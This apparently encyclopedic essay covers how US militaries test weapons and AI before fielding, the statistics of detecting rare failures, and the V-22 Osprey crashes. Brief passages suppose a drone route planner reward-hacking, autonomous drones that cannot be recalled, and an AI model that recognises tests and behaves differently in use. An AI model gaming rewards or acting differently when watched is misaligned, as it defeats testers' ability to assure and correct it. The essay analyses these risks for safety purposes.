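# Accident and loss-of-control risk when AI is fielded quickly by militaries

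## How weapons are tested before combat, and what gets shortened

Fielding is the delivery of a weapon or military software to the units that will use it in operations. Armed forces normally test a new system in several stages before fielding it. They use the results to build assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Compressed fielding shortens the time from development to use, with officials running tests faster, overlapping them with use, or skipping some. Many of the systems now fielded this way are learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. They can fail in ways that testers of guns and aircraft seldom had to look for.

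The United States publishes much of its testing policy, so its practice is the easiest to follow. The responsible agency is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since late 2025.

### One tool, stage by stage

A small armed drone might use a target-recognition tool built on a neural network, a large mathematical function that engineers have fitted to several hundred thousand labelled photographs. The network marks anything in the camera image that resembles an armoured vehicle and gives it a confidence score. A soldier at a ground station then decides whether to fire.

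Developmental testing comes first. The developer and government engineers try to find out whether the design works and where its limits lie. For an aircraft, they can state the limits in a few numbers (altitude, speed, weather) and use physics to predict where behaviour will change abruptly, for instance near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that in most cases no comparable theory exists for learned systems. A very small change in the input can flip the output, and the conditions that cause errors may be scattered through the middle of the normal operating range. A conventional test plan samples some conditions and interpolates between them, so it can miss these errors. The drone tool might do well at noon and at dusk, from 500 metres and from 2,000, and still mistake a bus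 for a tank at 1,200 metres in late-afternoon light. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst case with adversarial tests, using each result to choose the next test. Developmental testing should also reveal gaps in the training data, such as a lack of vehicles under snow.

Software verification covers both the network and the code around it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs later-stage testing of military AI, lists several techniques. Fuzz testing feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. Combinatorial testing checks how input settings interact. Differential testing compares similar programs and treats disagreement between them as a sign of a fault. These techniques look for ordinary bugs, such as a program treating a frozen video frame as live or storing a latitude in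 the longitude field. Either bug could send a missile to the wrong place even if the network's recognition is good.

In operational testing, ordinary military users try a system under realistic conditions to learn whether it would work in combat. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the testing of 13 weapons in *Test and Evaluation* (1997). One was the Javelin, an infantry antitank missile. Pentagon overseers insisted that soldiers carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them, and some of those missiles then failed to leave the launch tube. The cause was a badly designed wiring harness on an external pin, which the Army redesigned. A bench test of a fresh missile would probably not have revealed the flaw.

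For the drone tool, the counterparts are dust on the lens, enemy crews who hang nets over their vehicles, and a soldier in the tenth hour of a shift. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to hold back a set of test data from the developers, including examples unlike anything in the training set, so that the network cannot pass just because the examples are familiar. Testers must also examine whether users can predict what the tool will do and notice when it behaves oddly. But the manual leaves a large gap by excluding generative AI (the kind behind chatbots) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for success at a task) until test procedures for them mature.

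Live-fire testing means shooting real munitions at a vehicle loaded for combat to see whether its crew would survive, or firing a new missile at a realistic target to see whether it does enough damage. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, requires it for major systems with features that protect their users and for large munitions programmes. The requirement would probably not cover an uncrewed drone, but it might cover the drone's missile. For AI, the Pentagon has extended live-fire testing to include attacks on the model, such as poisoned training data and targets that an enemy has altered to fool it. Safety certification deals with hazards to one's own side, such as a drone arming its missile on the ground. If the drone could select and attack targets with no further human decision, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons would also require one review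 before formal development and another before fielding.

Operator training guards against errors in use. For example, a soldier has to learn that a confidence score of 90 per cent does not mean that nine out of ten marked objects are tanks. Services can neglect training even for simple weapons. GAO reported that overseers planning a Javelin test discovered that the Army had no tactical doctrine for the missile.

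The next stage is monitoring after release. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). Its report, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), treats it as certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data. Someone must therefore watch for falling performance, then either retrain and retest the model or switch back to an earlier version. Commercial firms do this over constant, fast data links, which forward units often lack. Monitoring is also the last chance to find an escaped defect, a fault that every test stage missed.

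The Air Force traditionally required an aircraft to pass each stage before moving to the next. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to the designers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee concluded that this division, which had served for some 70 years, doesn't work for AI, because engineers keep retraining the model and the testing never ends. It also found that the few AI capabilities it knew of in major Air Force programmes, such as the image-analysis effort Project Maven, had been added to systems already in the field, outside the normal acquisition process. The imagined drone tool could easily be added the same way and skip some of the stages.

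### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

Before 1983 each military service largely planned, ran and graded its own operational tests. Test agencies often answered to the organisations developing the weapons, according to the National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998). A 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, but GAO auditors found that the reports left out results and known weaknesses. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) points to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures as the scandals behind the 1983 reform.

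Congress responded in 1983 by creating the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the operational test office). According to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, Congress acted over vehement objections from Pentagon leaders. Programme managers win promotion by getting a weapon to its next milestone, so they have reason to keep quiet about data that might delay it. The National Research Council panel names this as a primary motive for the law. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) quotes Senator William Roth making this point at a hearing that June. He said that contractors want to reach production as fast as possible, and so do the Pentagon's officers and civilians, whose reputations are at stake. He saw many benefits in speed, "as long as we have an independent check".

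Under the operational testing section of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches, until initial operational testing is complete and the Pentagon's director of operational testing has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in roles they would fill in combat, and computer modelling or simulation alone does not count. The law restricts production but not use, so a weapon can lawfully reach a combat unit before its operational test is finished. If the Pentagon decides to send a weapon into operational use early, the director must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

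In its early years, the office sometimes copied the services' own reports word for word. By 1997, GAO judged that its oversight had made testing more realistic and more thorough. For example, the Air Force considered a mass parachute drop from the C-17 transport aircraft unnecessary before the decision on full production, but the office forced the test. It confirmed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could make parachutes oscillate, partly deflate or collapse. Service officials complained throughout that much of the extra testing was unnecessary or too expensive, and in 1995 Congress considered abolishing the office. The dispute continues, and POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* criticises a 2025 order that cut the staff by more than half.

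### Twelve years, and three ways to shorten them

The case for speed starts with how slow the normal process is. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) put the expected time to a first usable capability at about 12 years, averaged over 79 major programmes, up from 10 years in 2019. By the time of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the average had passed 12 years, and the auditors expected it to rise further. GAO told Congress in June 2026 that commercial technology moves in cycles of months.

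Testing accounts for only part of those years. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes the unrealistic plans that many programmes start with, although programme managers often blame delays on the problems that tests find. If GAO is right, cutting tests would save less time than advocates hope and would leave the faults unfixed.

There are three ways to compress fielding, and they differ in what happens to the evidence.

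Officials can run the same tests faster. They can automate the repeat tests that follow each software change, or let developmental and operational testers share data so that neither group repeats the other's work. Faster testing need not be less informative, provided that it measures the same thing. For example, simulating a thousand flights in an evening can save time without weakening the test if the simulated dust resembles real dust.

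Militaries can also overlap testing with production or use, so that test results come after the decision they should have informed. GAO found that engineers made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin missile after its 1993 operational test, yet the Army originally planned no further operational test until 1998, more than a year after full production began. If those changes had introduced a fault, soldiers would have carried faulty missiles until then. Faults found late are easier to fix in software than in an airframe because engineers can replace software overnight, but only if somebody notices the fault and the update reaches the unit.

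The third way is to leave tests out, so that the missing evidence can come only from combat, if it comes at all. Sometimes this requires a waiver, which is permission to proceed although a required test or standard has not been met. For example, the Secretary of Defense can waive live-fire tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and in wartime the President can suspend the live-fire law. Often managers can trim the test plan without a formal waiver, as they did with the flight tests of the V-22 Osprey. Dropping a test that duplicates another does little harm, but people under schedule pressure are poor judges of which tests are duplicates.

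AI helps shorten testing in two ways. It speeds up the work, because AI tools write code, generate test cases and sift flight data. It also creates pressure, because a government that sees rivals adopting AI fears being late. Both appear in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, which opens with the goal of global AI "dominance" and discusses AI-enabled warfare and AI-enabled capability development together. Faster work can give officials more evidence by the time they decide, since testers get more done in the same time. Pressure adds no evidence but changes how much missing evidence officials will tolerate. This problem long predates AI. GAO auditors worried in *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) that decision makers were neglecting test results because of the threat, a programme's national priority and long lead times.

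A shorter schedule weakens assurance when tests are omitted or overlapped, because the decision to field is then based on less evidence. Running tests faster need not have this effect. Faster development can still undermine testing indirectly. If AI lets a developer release a new version of the drone tool every week, a two-month field trial will produce results for a version that units no longer use.

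### Accident, misalignment and loss of control

Missing evidence matters because of what may then go wrong, and three different things can.

An accident is unintended harm from a system that its operators can still stop or correct. Suppose the drone tool labels a tractor towing a long pipe as a rocket launcher, and the soldier approves the strike. The strike kills the farmer, but the unit can still switch the tool off that afternoon.

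A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended. Suppose engineers train a route planner for reconnaissance drones by rewarding it for each enemy vehicle it finds, and it learns to circle a field of burnt-out wrecks because every pass earns the reward again. Engineers call this reward hacking, and the Department of Defense guidebook makes detecting it a key task of developmental testing. Misalignment need not hurt anyone, since the planner may only waste fuel, and a good test would expose the problem.

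Loss of control is a situation in which operators cannot stop, correct or recall a system in time when it acts against their intent. Suppose a commander launches a group of autonomous attack drones and then learns that friendly troops have entered the area. Enemy jamming blocks the recall order, and the drones attack. They are pursuing exactly the objective they received at launch, so they are not misaligned. Timing is the most important part of the definition, because the whole episode may last four minutes. A recall order that works perfectly on a test range with clear radio reception is weak evidence that it would work under jamming, and testers would have to jam the link themselves to find out.

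## How much testing it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose testers do jam the link, and the drones obey the recall order in all 30 trials. The true failure rate may still be well above zero, because a system that fails occasionally can pass 30 trials by luck.

### Thirty clean trials, or three hundred

Let p be the probability that a recall order fails, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so it satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and that of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n.

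As an illustration, 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 per cent, and 30 with a rate as high as about 10 per cent. If units later send 10,000 recall orders under jamming, up to 100 could fail in the first case and up to about 1,000 in the second. These are upper bounds, not forecasts. The system with 30 clean trials may be excellent, but 30 trials are too few to show it. If recall orders fail one time in 100, the system has a 74 per cent chance of passing 30 trials and a 5 per cent chance of passing 300.

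Medicine has the same problem. Surgeons who report no deaths in a series of operations have not shown that the risk is zero, according to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, analysts also apply the 3/n rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Weapons testers should do the same. If only 20 of the 300 trials took place in snow, only those 20 are evidence about snow, and the upper bound on the failure rate there is about 14 per cent. A short test programme therefore weakens the evidence in two ways, because it has fewer trials and can spread them over fewer conditions.

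Assuming that trials are independent is also optimistic. Thirty recall trials in one afternoon against a single jammer are closer to one trial repeated than to 30 separate ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses such doubts with conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then take the most pessimistic reliability compatible with those beliefs and the test record. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive such worst-case figures for the chance that software will run without failure in future.

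### What the later hours of testing buy

The 3/n rule assumes the system doesn't change during testing, but engineers fix the faults they find, so testing also improves the system. The standard model of this improvement in Pentagon programmes is the Crow-AMSAA model. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) traces it to a 1964 observation that the cumulative failures of aircraft accessories, plotted against test hours on logarithmic axes, rose in a nearly straight line.

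A straight line on such axes is a power law, N(t) = λt^β, where N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t hours of testing, λ sets the scale, and β describes how fast the system improves. Failures become less frequent over time if β is below 1 and continue at a constant rate if β is 1. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1). Once testing and repair stop, the rate stays at the value it had reached.

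Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.6. After 1,000 hours of testing, engineers have seen about 63 failures, and the system fails once every 26 hours. If they had stopped at 100 hours, they would have seen about 16 failures, and the system would fail once every 10.5 hours. Stopping early makes the failure rate about 2.5 times higher (10^0.4), whatever the value of λ. Over its first 1,000 hours of field use, a unit would experience 95 failures instead of 38.

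The same curve partly supports the case for speed, because testing finds fewer failures per hour as it goes on. The first tenth of the testing produced a quarter of the failures, and halving the failure rate that remained after 1,000 hours would mean continuing to about 5,700 hours. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the obscure ones later. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every test programme has to stop before it has found faults that rare.

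They also give test data from a real command-and-control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system between three and four times as reliable. A power law through the two failure counts has a β of about 0.48, so a tenfold cut in testing would have more than tripled this system's failure rate, a larger increase than in the illustration.

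That is one program, and β for a new weapon is a guess until testing is well under way. The National Research Council panel accepted using growth models to budget test hours, preferably with β taken from similar systems that have finished testing. It did not support using the models to predict future reliability without thorough validation, and it expected that validation would usually show the predictions failing beyond the very near future. Reliability growth is also specific to the test conditions. A system debugged in the cold may do worse in the heat, even though it has fewer faults than before. In the Pentagon's handbook, *MIL HDBK 189C*, AMSAA likewise tells managers to tailor the handbook's methods to their program.

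The curve also depends on repair, because testing doesn't improve reliability if nobody has time to diagnose the failures. The panel noted that faults found near the end of a test phase often come too late to be fixed in the repair period that follows. A manager who keeps all the test hours but shortens the gaps between phases may therefore lose much of the benefit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can also add a fault worse than the one it removed, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

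### Several stages, and what they all miss

A defect reaches units only if every stage of testing misses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system starts with 200 defects and that, working alone, developmental testing would catch 50 per cent of them, software verification 60 per cent, operational testing 70 per cent and safety certification 50 per cent. If the stages are independent, the shares they miss multiply to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, so 3 per cent of the defects, or 6, escape. Without operational testing, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, so 20 escape, more than three times as many.

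The multiplication works only if a fault that has slipped past one stage is no harder than average for the next stage to catch, which is rarely true. Suppose a method misses 10 per cent of easy faults and 90 per cent of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each, so that it misses half on average. Multiplying gives a survival rate of 25 per cent after two rounds, but 1 per cent of the easy faults and 81 per cent of the hard ones survive, which is 41 per cent overall. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that when one method is used repeatedly, the multiplied figure is always too low unless every fault is equally hard to find.

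The share of faults that survives two different methods can be higher or lower than the product of their average miss rates. If one method misses 10 per cent of the first kind of fault and 90 per cent of the second, and the other method does the reverse, only 9 per cent of each kind survive both (0.1 × 0.9). The surviving share equals the product of the average miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the two methods tend to miss the same faults. In these examples the covariance is +0.16 for the repeated method and −0.16 for the complementary pair.

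Now suppose 20 of the weapon's 200 defects appear only under enemy jamming. The table keeps each stage's average catch rate the same and varies which stages can find those 20 defects.

| Stages able to find the 20 jamming defects | Escaped defects, all four stages | Escaped defects, no operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6 | 20 |
| None | 23 | 32 |
| Operational testing only | 10 | 32 |

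If no test includes a jammer, four stages with good catch rates let through almost four times as many defects as the multiplication predicts. Dropping operational testing then adds only 9 escaped defects, fewer than the 14 in the independent case. If operational testing is the only stage with a jammer, dropping it adds 22, because no other stage can find the defects that jamming exposes. The Javelin's wiring fault was also this kind of defect, since it appeared only after soldiers had carried the missiles. A stage's average catch rate is a poor guide to whether officials can drop it, and they would do better to ask which faults only that stage can find. All four stages may also share some blind spots. An AI model that can recognise a test (evaluation awareness) could behave well in all of them and differently in use.

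### Failures too rare for any test programme

For some systems the tolerable failure rate is so low that no amount of testing could confirm it. Aviation authorities ask that critical systems on airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to observe a rare failure. If a flight computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 running side by side. Testing remains impractical even if bugs are fixed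 along the way. Extrapolating from the bug records of six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Redundancy protects less against rare failures when programs tend to fail together. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs and vote on every output, two of them should almost never be wrong at the same time, provided that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and different test methods tend to fail on the same inputs too.

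Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. After t hours without a failure, an observer with no other knowledge of the system should expect a 50% chance of another t hours without one. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially have believed the system was that reliable before the test began. Such a belief could come from a simple design or long experience with similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence added little for complex software.

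Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, because systems that act rarely usually need longer for each input and someone also has to check whether each answer was correct.

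An official under pressure to field a weapon could use this to argue for cutting tests, on the grounds that if testing could never have shown the weapon was safe enough, it matters little whether there are 300 trials or 30.

Running 300 trials instead of 30 makes very little difference for the rarest failures. A fault that occurs once in a million uses has a 0.03 per cent chance of appearing in 300 trials and a 0.003 per cent chance of appearing in 30, so either programme will almost certainly miss it. But for a fault that occurs once in 100 uses, the chances are 95 per cent and 26 per cent. Butler and Finelli's result concerns failure rates below one in ten million per hour. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military requirements are often less strict than civil ones, because a sophisticated weapon protects its users better from the enemy than a simple one does, even though its own faults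 put them at more risk. Nobody expects a target-recognition tool to err as rarely as once in a billion frames. It might err once in 1,000 frames or once in ten, and a few hundred trials can do much to establish which. Testing also leads to repairs, which remove faults even if nobody can measure the resulting reliability.

The impossibility argument means that, to guard against a rare catastrophic failure such as a drone turning on its own side, engineers have to design the system so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Even that rate takes 30,000 failure-free trials to support by the 3/n rule. The rest of the protection has to come from separate mechanisms. On the drone, one might be a simple timer that disarms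 the warhead after 20 minutes whatever the software does. If officials must cut tests, those of the timer should be among the last to go.

### When a new model replaces the tested one

These calculations apply only if units use the same system that testers tried. If an AI model is retrained frequently, units often will not, and the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. It is unclear how many of the 300 clean trials of the old recognition network would still count for its successor.

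*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the conservative Bayesian method to work out how much testing is needed. In one illustrative case, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old version fails in fewer than one use in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. There is then up to an 11 per cent chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong. In the worst case, the new version would then fail every time, so the assessor has to put its failure probability at 0.11, about a hundred times the old bound. Ten trials without a failure lower this to 0.005, mostly because they rule out software that always fails. A thousand lower it to about 0.001.

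Few engineers would believe that a retrained network might fail every time, so 0.11 is best read as a limit on what the old record alone can prove. Testing the new version helps even when time is short, since just ten clean trials bring the bound much of the way back down toward the old one of 0.001. But an assessor with only these beliefs cannot put the new version's failure probability below 0.001, however many clean trials follow.

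Much depends on the 90 per cent figure. After a small bug fix in conventional software, an engineer can show which code hasn't changed. Retraining can alter every number in a neural network, so there may be no unchanged part, and confidence that the new version is no worse has to come from new tests. Engineers can rerun a stored set of photographs overnight, though the new model may by then have been tuned to those pictures. Repeating a week of tests with tired soldiers, dust and a live jammer requires going back to the field.

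The old record also loses value when the software's surroundings change, even if the software doesn't. Ariane 5's engineers reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it, and they lost the rocket on its first flight.

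## The V-22 Osprey: flight tests cut to recover the schedule

In April 2000, a V-22 Osprey with 19 Marines aboard also crashed because it entered flight conditions beyond any that test pilots had tried. The Osprey is a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter, with a large rotor at each wingtip, then swings the rotors forward and flies like a propeller plane. Bell and Boeing build it, and the Marine Corps wanted it to replace transport helicopters that were about 30 years old.

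The programme as a whole was slow. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the Secretary of Defense appointed after a second fatal crash that December, the Pentagon began it in 1981 and planned to have the first Ospreys in service by 1992. The Army dropped out because of the cost. A later Defense Secretary tried to cancel the programme, but Congress kept funding it. Crashes in 1991 and 1992 destroyed two early aircraft. Flight tests of the production design began only in February 1997. They fell behind schedule at once, and managers tried to make up the time by cutting tests.

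### Why a tiltrotor rolls when one rotor loses lift

A rotor produces lift by driving air downwards. If a helicopter sinks fast with little forward speed, the air coming up past the rotor approaches the speed of the air going down. The flow then curls around the blade tips and back through the rotor in a ring, called a vortex ring state, and the rotor loses lift. Adding engine power, a natural response to sinking, makes the loss worse. The pilot can recover by lowering the nose and gaining forward speed to fly clear, but the aircraft loses height in the process. Navy and Marine helicopters had six known accidents of this kind between 1988 and the panel's review, five of which were hard landings.

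The Osprey's rotors sit side by side, and in helicopter mode the pilot turns the aircraft by tilting one rotor forward and the other back. Near the limit, the difference in tilt can put one rotor into vortex ring state while the other keeps producing lift, so the aircraft rolls towards the side that has lost lift. The panel found that the pilot or the automatic stabiliser can worsen the roll by trying to counter it, presumably because the correction demands more thrust from the failing rotor. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) quotes the operational test office's description of a sharp roll followed by a steep dive, with perhaps no chance of recovery at low altitude.

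The Osprey carries a lot of weight on fairly small rotors, which makes its downwash fast. In theory this gives some protection, because the aircraft must sink faster than a comparable helicopter before a vortex ring forms. But it also gains downward speed very easily. In a simulator, a pilot flying level at about 40 knots (74 km/h) pulled the thrust lever all the way back, and within three seconds the aircraft was sinking at more than 3,000 feet a minute, or 15 metres a second. Rotorcraft airspeed indicators are unreliable below 40 knots, so the pilot may not know how slowly the aircraft is flying.

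### From 103 test conditions to 33

The original plan for testing how the Osprey handled under its flight control system had 103 test conditions, with various speeds, weights and rates of descent. GAO found that managers cut these to 49 to make up for cost overruns and delays, and that test pilots flew only 33 of those. The other 16 were all at high gross weights, at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots. The Osprey would meet such conditions in ordinary use, because a transport full of troops is heavy and slow when it comes in to land.

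To save time, the managers also ran tests concurrently, stretched the intervals between maintenance, and proposed doing more of the work in simulators. The operational testers later reported that the contractor's simulator did not reproduce the loss of control in a fast descent. A simulator can reproduce only aerodynamics that someone has measured or worked out, so the contractor's was a poor substitute for the flights that would have supplied the measurements.

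Before the operational evaluation, the managers requested 21 waivers. One covered the rate of failures and false alarms, 11 covered serious deficiencies that developmental testers had already found, and 9 covered requirements the aircraft could not yet meet. The aircraft was not cleared to fly in icing conditions, practise air combat manoeuvres or refuel in the air. The waivers are good evidence that it was unfinished, but they do not explain the crash that followed, because none of those GAO describes concerns vortex ring state.

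The pilots' manual bears more directly on it. The manual warned against sinking faster than 800 feet a minute at speeds below 40 knots, but a wording error put this warning under "settling with power", which to naval pilots means having too little engine power to hold height. They call vortex ring state "power settling", and the manual contained nothing about it. The Army uses the two terms the other way round, and both the engineer who wrote the warning and the safety analyst who assessed the hazard in 1995 had trained as Army pilots. The analyst rated the hazard potentially catastrophic but unlikely, listed training as the safeguard, and did not mention a roll.

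### The crash at Marana

On the night of 8 April 2000, two Ospreys approached the airport at Marana, Arizona, during the operational evaluation. The lead pilot had started down late and had a tailwind, so he was descending steeply. His wingman began swinging his rotors up to the helicopter position 11 seconds after him, ballooned upwards, and then sank at more than 3,900 feet a minute, presumably to keep his place in the formation. At about 300 feet, flying at 40 knots and sinking at more than 2,000 feet a minute, the second aircraft went out of control. It hit the ground upside down and nose first, killing all 19 Marines aboard. (Route Fifty's *At JAG's behest, Navy reviews Osprey's software* (2001) gives the toll as 29, which is wrong.)

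The Marine Corps's legal investigators concluded that the steep, slow approach had most likely put the aircraft into vortex ring state, a blade stall or both, and that poor coordination by the lead crew had contributed. They were also troubled by how easily it had happened. They wrote that a helicopter in the same position would probably have hit the ground upright, whereas the Osprey rolled without warning. In 2016 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work rejected the view that the pilots' drive to complete the mission had been the fatal factor.

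### Would the deleted tests have exposed the danger?

GAO argued that the original test plan would have provided considerable knowledge about the conditions in which the Osprey can suddenly lose control. The operational testers wrote that the manual did not adequately explain the hazard or warn pilots of it because developmental testing of fast descents was incomplete. The operational test office added that officials knew vortex ring state was possible when they set the flight limits, but that the aircraft's attitude afterwards "was not expected". Test pilots flying at 10,000 feet could have discovered that the aircraft rolls, and they would have had room to recover.

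The descent rates make it less certain that the deleted tests would have revealed the danger. Before the crash, test pilots had flown ten test points below 40 knots to check that the 800-foot-a-minute warning was safe, and the fastest descent was 1,700 feet a minute. After the crash, the Navy ordered flights designed to find the danger. In the first 57 test events, the pilots entered full vortex ring state seven times, always below 40 knots and at sink rates between 2,600 and 3,900 feet a minute. GAO does not give the descent rates of the deleted conditions, but a test that stopped at 2,000 feet a minute could well have passed without incident and made everybody more confident. The 16 deleted conditions with a heavy aircraft might have been especially unlikely to reveal the problem, since the panel reasoned that a heavier Osprey has to sink faster before the ring forms.

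Developmental testers had also done little formation flying, making only four flights totalling 11.7 hours. Investigators could not rule out that the lead aircraft's wake had contributed to the Marana crash, and pilots reported two other uncommanded rolls in formation during the operational evaluation.

The cuts probably made the accident more likely, though this is not proven. The decision to stop testing at a descent rate of 1,700 feet a minute may have mattered more than the number of tests. Naval Air Systems Command, which runs the programme, chose not to test further after the operational test team assured it that a limit of 800 feet a minute would be acceptable. The limit was conservative, and pilots who respected it would probably have been safe. But the Marana crew went well past it, and the panel doubted that the pilots clearly understood the threat. In the series model of escaped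 defects, operational testing caught a fault that developmental testing had missed, but it did so through an accident with 15 passengers aboard.

### A reset button that made things worse

The second crash, on 11 December 2000, killed four Marines near Jacksonville, North Carolina. The aircraft, from the Corps's first operational Osprey squadron, was on a routine night training flight. A bundle of wires had rubbed against a titanium hydraulic line in one of the wingtip engine housings until the line burst. The rotor on that side then responded more slowly than the other, a condition that simulations had shown to be difficult but flyable.

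When a warning light came on, the crew followed the published procedure, which was to press the reset button for the flight controls. They pressed it eight to ten times in 20 seconds, according to Nextgov's *Corps cites software failure in Osprey crash*. Because of a software fault, each reset caused rapid changes in the pitch of the rotor blades. One rotor lagged behind the other, so the aircraft swerved, lost speed and stalled. It crashed 30 seconds after the hydraulic line failed. The general who presented the findings said the crew had reacted exactly as they were trained to and were not at fault.

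An almost identical hydraulic failure had occurred that February, shortly after take-off. The pilot landed back on the runway before he had time to press the button, so nobody discovered the software problem. According to CBS News' *Marines Knew Of Osprey Flaw*, mechanics had also been reporting chafed hydraulic lines since June 1999. After the crash, inspectors found some chafing on all eight remaining Ospreys.

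The 103 flight-test conditions have little to do with this accident. They concerned handling in the air, while finding the software fault required a laboratory test that combined the real software, a failed hydraulic line and a pilot pressing the button. Boeing had a rig for testing the hydraulics and software together, but had never run the software against this failure. When engineers verified the software in 1996, they checked such failure cases only by analysis. The 1997 flight tests had not yet begun, so the attempt to recover their schedule cannot explain the missing laboratory test.

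The programme also used analysis to meet its reliability requirement of no more than one catastrophic flight-control failure in 10 million flight hours. Testing could not have confirmed this figure, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, and by the end of 2000 the Osprey had flown fewer than 4,000 hours in its test phases. The calculation relied on predicted failure rates for the components, but the hydraulic parts were failing more often than predicted.

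### Unsound or only unfinished?

The review panel found no evidence that the tiltrotor concept was fundamentally flawed. It noted that the Osprey had met all 13 of its key performance requirements and that no existing aircraft could do the same job. But the panel judged the aircraft clearly too unreliable for operational units, and warned that pushing it into routine service might cause more deaths. GAO examined whether the Osprey was ready for full production and concluded that it was not. This is consistent with the panel's view of the concept, which could be sound and still need years of testing.

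The panel and GAO also blamed similar incentives. The panel wrote that Pentagon testing had become largely a "report card" for cutting or cancelling programmes, so engineers no longer did enough testing simply to explore a design. GAO described managers who put off difficult tests because a failure could cost them funding. If that is right, schedule pressure removes the hard tests first, and those are the most likely to find something new.

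General James Jones, the head of the Marine Corps, instead compared the Osprey to the F-117 stealth fighter at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *V-22 Osprey Program* (2001). The F-117 first flew in 1981. Three had crashed by the time the Pentagon declassified it in 1988, and three more crashed before 1997, yet it gave the country a unique capability. He suggested that if the public had been able to watch, critics would have called the F-117 risky and not ready, as they were now calling the Osprey.

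The panel's figures partly support him. The Osprey had three major accidents in 3,883 hours of development and operational testing, or 77 per 100,000 hours, compared with 79 for the F-14A fighter and 50 for the F-16A at the same stage. But three accidents in that many hours are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 16 to about 226. The Osprey's accidents had also killed more people than those of all the other aircraft in the comparison combined. The F-117 carries one pilot, while a transport may carry two dozen passengers. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who wanted to scrap the Osprey because it had crashed, but it doesn't justify the missing tests. Jones told Congress that events rather than a timeline should now set the programme's pace. General John Dailey, who chaired the panel, conceded that with hindsight more testing would perhaps have helped.

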